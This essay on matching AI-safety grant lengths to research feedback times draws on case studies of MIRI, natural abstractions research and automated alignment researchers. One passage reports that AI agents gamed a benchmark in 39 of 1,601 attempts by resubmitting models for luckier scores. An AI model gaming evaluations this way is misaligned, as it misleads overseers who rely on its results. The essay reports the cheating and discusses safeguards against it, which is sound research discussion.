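In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) tried to find out how the fund's early grants had turned out. He looked up public information about each one, largely on his own. He did not contact the grantees, which would have taken much more effort, and he was partly interested in how much an outsider could learn without doing so.

This method works well for grants that led to papers, public posts or new organisations. Like a study of published papers, it misses ideas that failed without leaving a public record, so it tends to favour legible work even if the funder did not. It also lacks a comparison group of similar people with longer grants, so it cannot show whether more time would have led to better or riskier research.

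No controlled study appears to have compared short and long grants in AI safety. One obstacle is the small size of the field. A trial that randomly assigned researchers to six-month or two-year grants would need about 290 people in each group, as in the proposed trial of failing projects, to detect whether longer grants raised the share who took on hard-to-assess work from 20% to 30%. The Long-Term Future Fund's list contains 60 grants with stated lengths of six to twelve months, made over 16 months. At that rate, the fund would have needed about 13 years to make the required 580 or so grants, which is longer than it existed.

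A funder could get weaker evidence much sooner by asking every applicant what they would work on if the same yearly pay lasted two years instead of one. The funder would have to promise that the answer would not affect its decision, since applicants might otherwise describe bolder plans than they intended to pursue. Reviewers could then judge how risky each applicant's one-year and two-year plans were, without knowing which was which. The answers would be stated intentions, like those in the survey by Myers and Tham, but they would come from people who live on their grants.

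## How soon an alignment agenda can show whether it works

Nearly two-thirds of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants with a stated length ran for six months or less. In six months, researchers can train a small AI model hundreds of times and measure whether it lies less often, but they can rarely find out whether a new mathematical theory of AI systems is useful. Funders could allow for this difference by making each grant long enough for the work to produce some evidence of whether it is succeeding.

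### Matching the grant to the evidence

Let P be the months a researcher needs to prepare, R the months of work from then until the first informative result, and D the months the funder takes to decide on renewal. The rule sets the length of the grant at

L = P + R + D.

Suppose a theorist needs 18 months to reach a first result, including three to learn the relevant mathematics, and the funder takes three months to decide on a renewal. The grant should last 21 months so that the theorist can apply with the result in hand and avoid a gap in funding. On a 12-month grant, the theorist would have to apply in month nine, halfway to the result, and reviewers could judge only the plan and the person.

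A result is informative if it would probably have been different had the agenda been unsound. Suppose one agenda in five is sound, and at month nine reviewers like the progress reports of 90% of sound agendas and 85% of unsound ones. A favorable review then raises the chance that an agenda is sound from 20% to only 21%, and an unfavorable one lowers it to 14%. Suppose also that 60% of sound agendas and 15% of unsound ones pass a test at month 18. Passing raises the chance from 20% to 50%, and failing lowers it to 11%.

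Deciding too early also wastes money. Suppose a funder pays each of ten theorists $80,000 a year, then renews eight of them, more or less at random, for another nine months. The funder spends $1.28 million and learns how eight agendas turned out, at $160,000 each. Ten 21-month grants would cost $1.4 million, or $140,000 for each agenda tested. Deciding early saves money only if the funder can already tell good work from bad.

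The table applies the rule to three agendas. The times are illustrative.

| Agenda | Preparation and first result | Grant if decisions take 3 months | Grant if decisions take 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing a fault that a benchmark already measures | 3 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| An interpretability experiment | 6 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| A new theory | 18 months | 21 months | 19 months |

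So the rule would leave many six-month grants as they are. The rule also matters less for first grants meant to test the researcher, because a mentor may be able to judge someone's ability in a few months, long before anyone can judge their theory.

### From half an hour to several years

The fastest feedback comes from work on faults that researchers can already measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of small language models. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and a separate program then scored the model on several benchmarks. That speed depends on slower work. Other people had to build the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues had to validate each one. They also warn that benchmarks need reworking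 as models improve.

Experiments in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, can take months and still teach researchers little. In late 2023 and early 2024, John Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that worked by changing concepts inside an image-generating network. The editor did not work very well, and they learned little from the failure. They later called the project a major mistake.

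Even a clear interpretability result may answer a smaller question than the one a funder cares about. In a discussion with Wentworth at the end of 2024, someone working in the field said that researchers were far from being able to tell whether an AI system would kill people, and were still asking basic questions about how a network's parts combine. Wentworth worried that findings about current networks might not apply to future ones. A researcher can learn within months whether a method works on one model, but has to wait for the next generation of models to learn whether it still works.

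Theory gets some of its feedback quickly, because a counterexample can refute a claim in an afternoon. When Wentworth asked why technical box-and-arrow diagrams seem able to describe almost anything, readers answered with the freezing point of methanol, which depends on too many interactions to draw. Such criticism can eliminate a bad idea, but it can't show that the remaining ones will help make AI safe. Wentworth argues in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that researchers don't yet have the right framing of the problem. If so, they will also disagree about what would count as a solution.

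### The programme that MIRI gave up

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began a research programme alongside its existing work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to pursue goals. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* announced the programme. The researchers hoped to find a practical basis for building AI that people could align, without the usual method of training neural networks by gradually adjusting them.

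Outsiders could see very little of this work. In its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI explained the ideas behind the programme, appealed for engineers to join it, and said it would no longer share its research by default. By the end of 2019, MIRI had hired eight more research staff, and a ninth was due to start. It described its progress as steady but said the concrete results so far were disappointing.

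A year later, the programme's leaders gave it up as their main effort. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that it had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. They stopped partly because the work was slow, and Soares thought advanced AI might arrive before such work could influence how anyone built it.

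No funder appears to have forced this decision. MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. People with money and the freedom to change course can evidently abandon failing work, though here it took almost four years. MIRI reported that the pandemic may have helped. Many of its researchers had moved to the countryside to live and work in small groups, and found that they ran more decisive experiments and changed direction more often.

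The failure does not show that starting the programme was a mistake, because one failure is too little evidence to judge whether the odds were good. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee gave the personal view that an ambitious research push, which the employee dated to 2020 and 2021, was "absolutely the right bet" even though it produced essentially nothing. That push may have been the end of the same programme.

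### Natural abstractions

When Wentworth began his project in 2021 to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, he said that the tools needed for a test did not yet exist. Evan Hubinger, who recommended the Long-Term Future Fund's grant for the project that spring, did not expect the analysis to change his mind much about whether AI systems would be aligned by default. He valued the work for what it might reveal about how models use concepts.

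Wentworth explains in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that he gave himself six months before he would stop and re-evaluate. By then he had a mathematical result about which information survives over long distances. In a box of gas, for example, the molecules collide chaotically, so any small uncertainty about their positions soon grows until the details are useless for prediction. Only a few quantities, such as the total energy and the number of molecules, still help. Any observer, human or machine, would do well to describe the gas in those terms, which makes them natural abstractions.

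In his 2022 update to *The Plan*, an annual account of his strategy, Wentworth reported that theoretical progress had been considerably faster than he expected, and practical progress slightly slower. He noted that this pattern can be a sign of a theory losing touch with reality, but he was not yet worried. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gave formal proofs of several of his results and criticised the agenda's progress. It pointed out that almost two years after the project began, nobody had run a major empirical test, although testing was the original reason for developing the theory.

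Later that year Wentworth and Lorell made the theory work with approximations, removing a limitation that had held it back. The failed image editor was their attempt to use the improved theory. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth called the improved theory a major foothold but said they still had to find the next one, and described the search as wide open. One reader replied that the theory did not look like much progress and had come from too few examples, though he had not followed it closely since mid-2024.

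### What a reviewer could have known

The table sets out what a well-informed outsider could have learned about each programme.

| Time since the start | MIRI's programme (from 2017) | Natural abstractions (from 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Its general aims | An early theorem, but no major test |
| 3 years | Steady progress by MIRI's account, with disappointing results | A better theory, outside criticism and a failed application |
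| 5 years | Its leaders had given it up more than a year earlier | A partial theory, with the main question still open |

After one year, a reviewer would have had almost no evidence about whether either agenda was sound, and a 12-month grant would have forced a decision even earlier. After three years, anyone could check Wentworth's proofs and read his critics, while a reviewer of MIRI's programme had to rely on the word of the people running it. When research is secret, funders take longer to learn whether it is sound, even if the researchers are learning quickly.

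The cases also show a weakness in the rule. A reviewer would not yet have had a decisive result eighteen months into either programme. Wentworth had theorems by then, but not the test he had set out to make possible. A funder that waited for an answer to the main question might have to guarantee five years or more of funding, which few would do for an unproven theory.

A more realistic approach is to agree at the start on a smaller result that would change the funder's mind. Wentworth advises applicants who work on theory to sketch possible empirical tests, and a funder could ask for one test with a date. For natural abstractions, the test might have been whether the theory could pick out the same few summary variables that physicists already use in three well-understood systems. Failing would be a good reason to reconsider, though passing would not prove that neural networks use the same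 concepts as people.

### When quick results mislead

A funder that follows the rule may come to prefer work with quick results. At $80,000 a year, one 21-month theory grant costs as much as seven three-month benchmark projects. If the funder counts results, theory will look like poor value even if the benchmarks measure something unimportant. The funder should therefore base a grant's length on the length of the feedback loop, and judge separately whether the result will be worth having.

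Chen and colleagues show how a quick measure can be misleading. When their agents tried to improve a model's score on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests, but they did when the agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. A researcher on a short grant might be tempted to do the same.

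The study guarded against these problems with a benchmark the agents never saw and with simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. A funder could similarly have another team repeat a grantee's main result on a model the grantee has not used. A month-long replication would add a month to R but give the funder better evidence for the renewal decision.

### Can researchers estimate their own feedback time?

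The rule gives researchers a reason to exaggerate how long their work will take. A theorist who needs 12 months to reach a result but claims to need 18 gains six more months of guaranteed pay, worth $40,000 at the rate used above. Reviewers who know less about the work may struggle to challenge the claim.

The case histories suggest that optimism can be as much of a problem. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than MIRI had expected. Wentworth and Lorell tried to rush from theory to a working product by taking the easiest option at every step, and it didn't work. Two cases prove little, but a funder that assumes every estimate is too long could easily make a grant too short to produce a result.

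A funder could weaken the incentive to exaggerate how long a project will take by letting researchers who finish early spend the remaining months on new work of their choice. Padding the estimate would still bring extra money, but nobody would have a reason to hide an early result. The funder could also record each estimate and compare it with the time the work took. After 30 grants of one kind, it would know roughly how long such work takes and could rely less on applicants' estimates.

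### Faster AI and shorter loops

AI is already shortening some feedback loops. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Chen and colleagues then gave teams of five agents up to 48 hours to work on each of ten faults. The best methods reduced all ten and mostly still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

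They also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents found a better method for all seven faults the researchers tackled, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so a full search by five of them cost at most $960, not counting the graphics processors. One researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

The contest was uneven because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. Two of the three researchers also worked at Anthropic, which makes the AI model behind the agents. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its later title narrows the claim by dropping "reliably" and adding "well-characterized". Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate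 alignment failures* cautions that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

The study is still good evidence that an idea for fixing a measurable fault can now get its first test within a day. It provides much less evidence about slower work. Chen and colleagues expect that some faults will appear only when AI systems work on their own for days, and that researchers will need many long runs to observe them. The agents would have no score to improve for faults that nobody has yet learned to measure.

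Forecasts of when AI could take over more of the research differ by many years. At the end of 2024, Wentworth expected AI that could improve itself without help in two to three years, or by about the end of 2027, if the excitement about models trained to reason at length was justified. He thought it more likely that the excitement was overblown, in which case about ten years seemed reasonable.

A 21-month grant that starts in October 2026 ends in July 2028, after his early date and well before his late one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that, by the end of 2027, AI can do the planned work for almost nothing. A researcher who can't change the plan would waste an average of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 months of a 21-month grant, or 0.3 × 45 = 13.5 months of a five-year one. Freedom to change the work removes most of this waste, as it does when projects fail early, so uncertainty about AI is mainly an argument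 against long grants with fixed plans.

The possibility that advanced AI will arrive soon also affects which agendas are worth funding. A theory that needs ten years will come too late if advanced AI arrives in three, however the funder divides up the payments. That was part of Soares's reasoning in 2020. But if AI agents take over the work that benchmarks can score, human researchers may be most useful on problems without benchmarks, which have the longest feedback loops. Wentworth plans to stay with foundational theory until very late even if AI advances quickly, because he expects to need that understanding to tell real progress from worthless AI output. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues, more optimistically, that automated researchers could do much of the work of testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate AI output.

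For work with quick tests, the slowest step may soon be the funder's decision. If agents cut the preparation and first result in the benchmark example from three months to two weeks, but the funder takes three months to decide, the grant would still have to last three and a half months, most of it spent waiting for the decision. If the funder decided in one month, the grant could be six weeks. The theorist who needs 18 months to think would still need a grant of at least 19 months.
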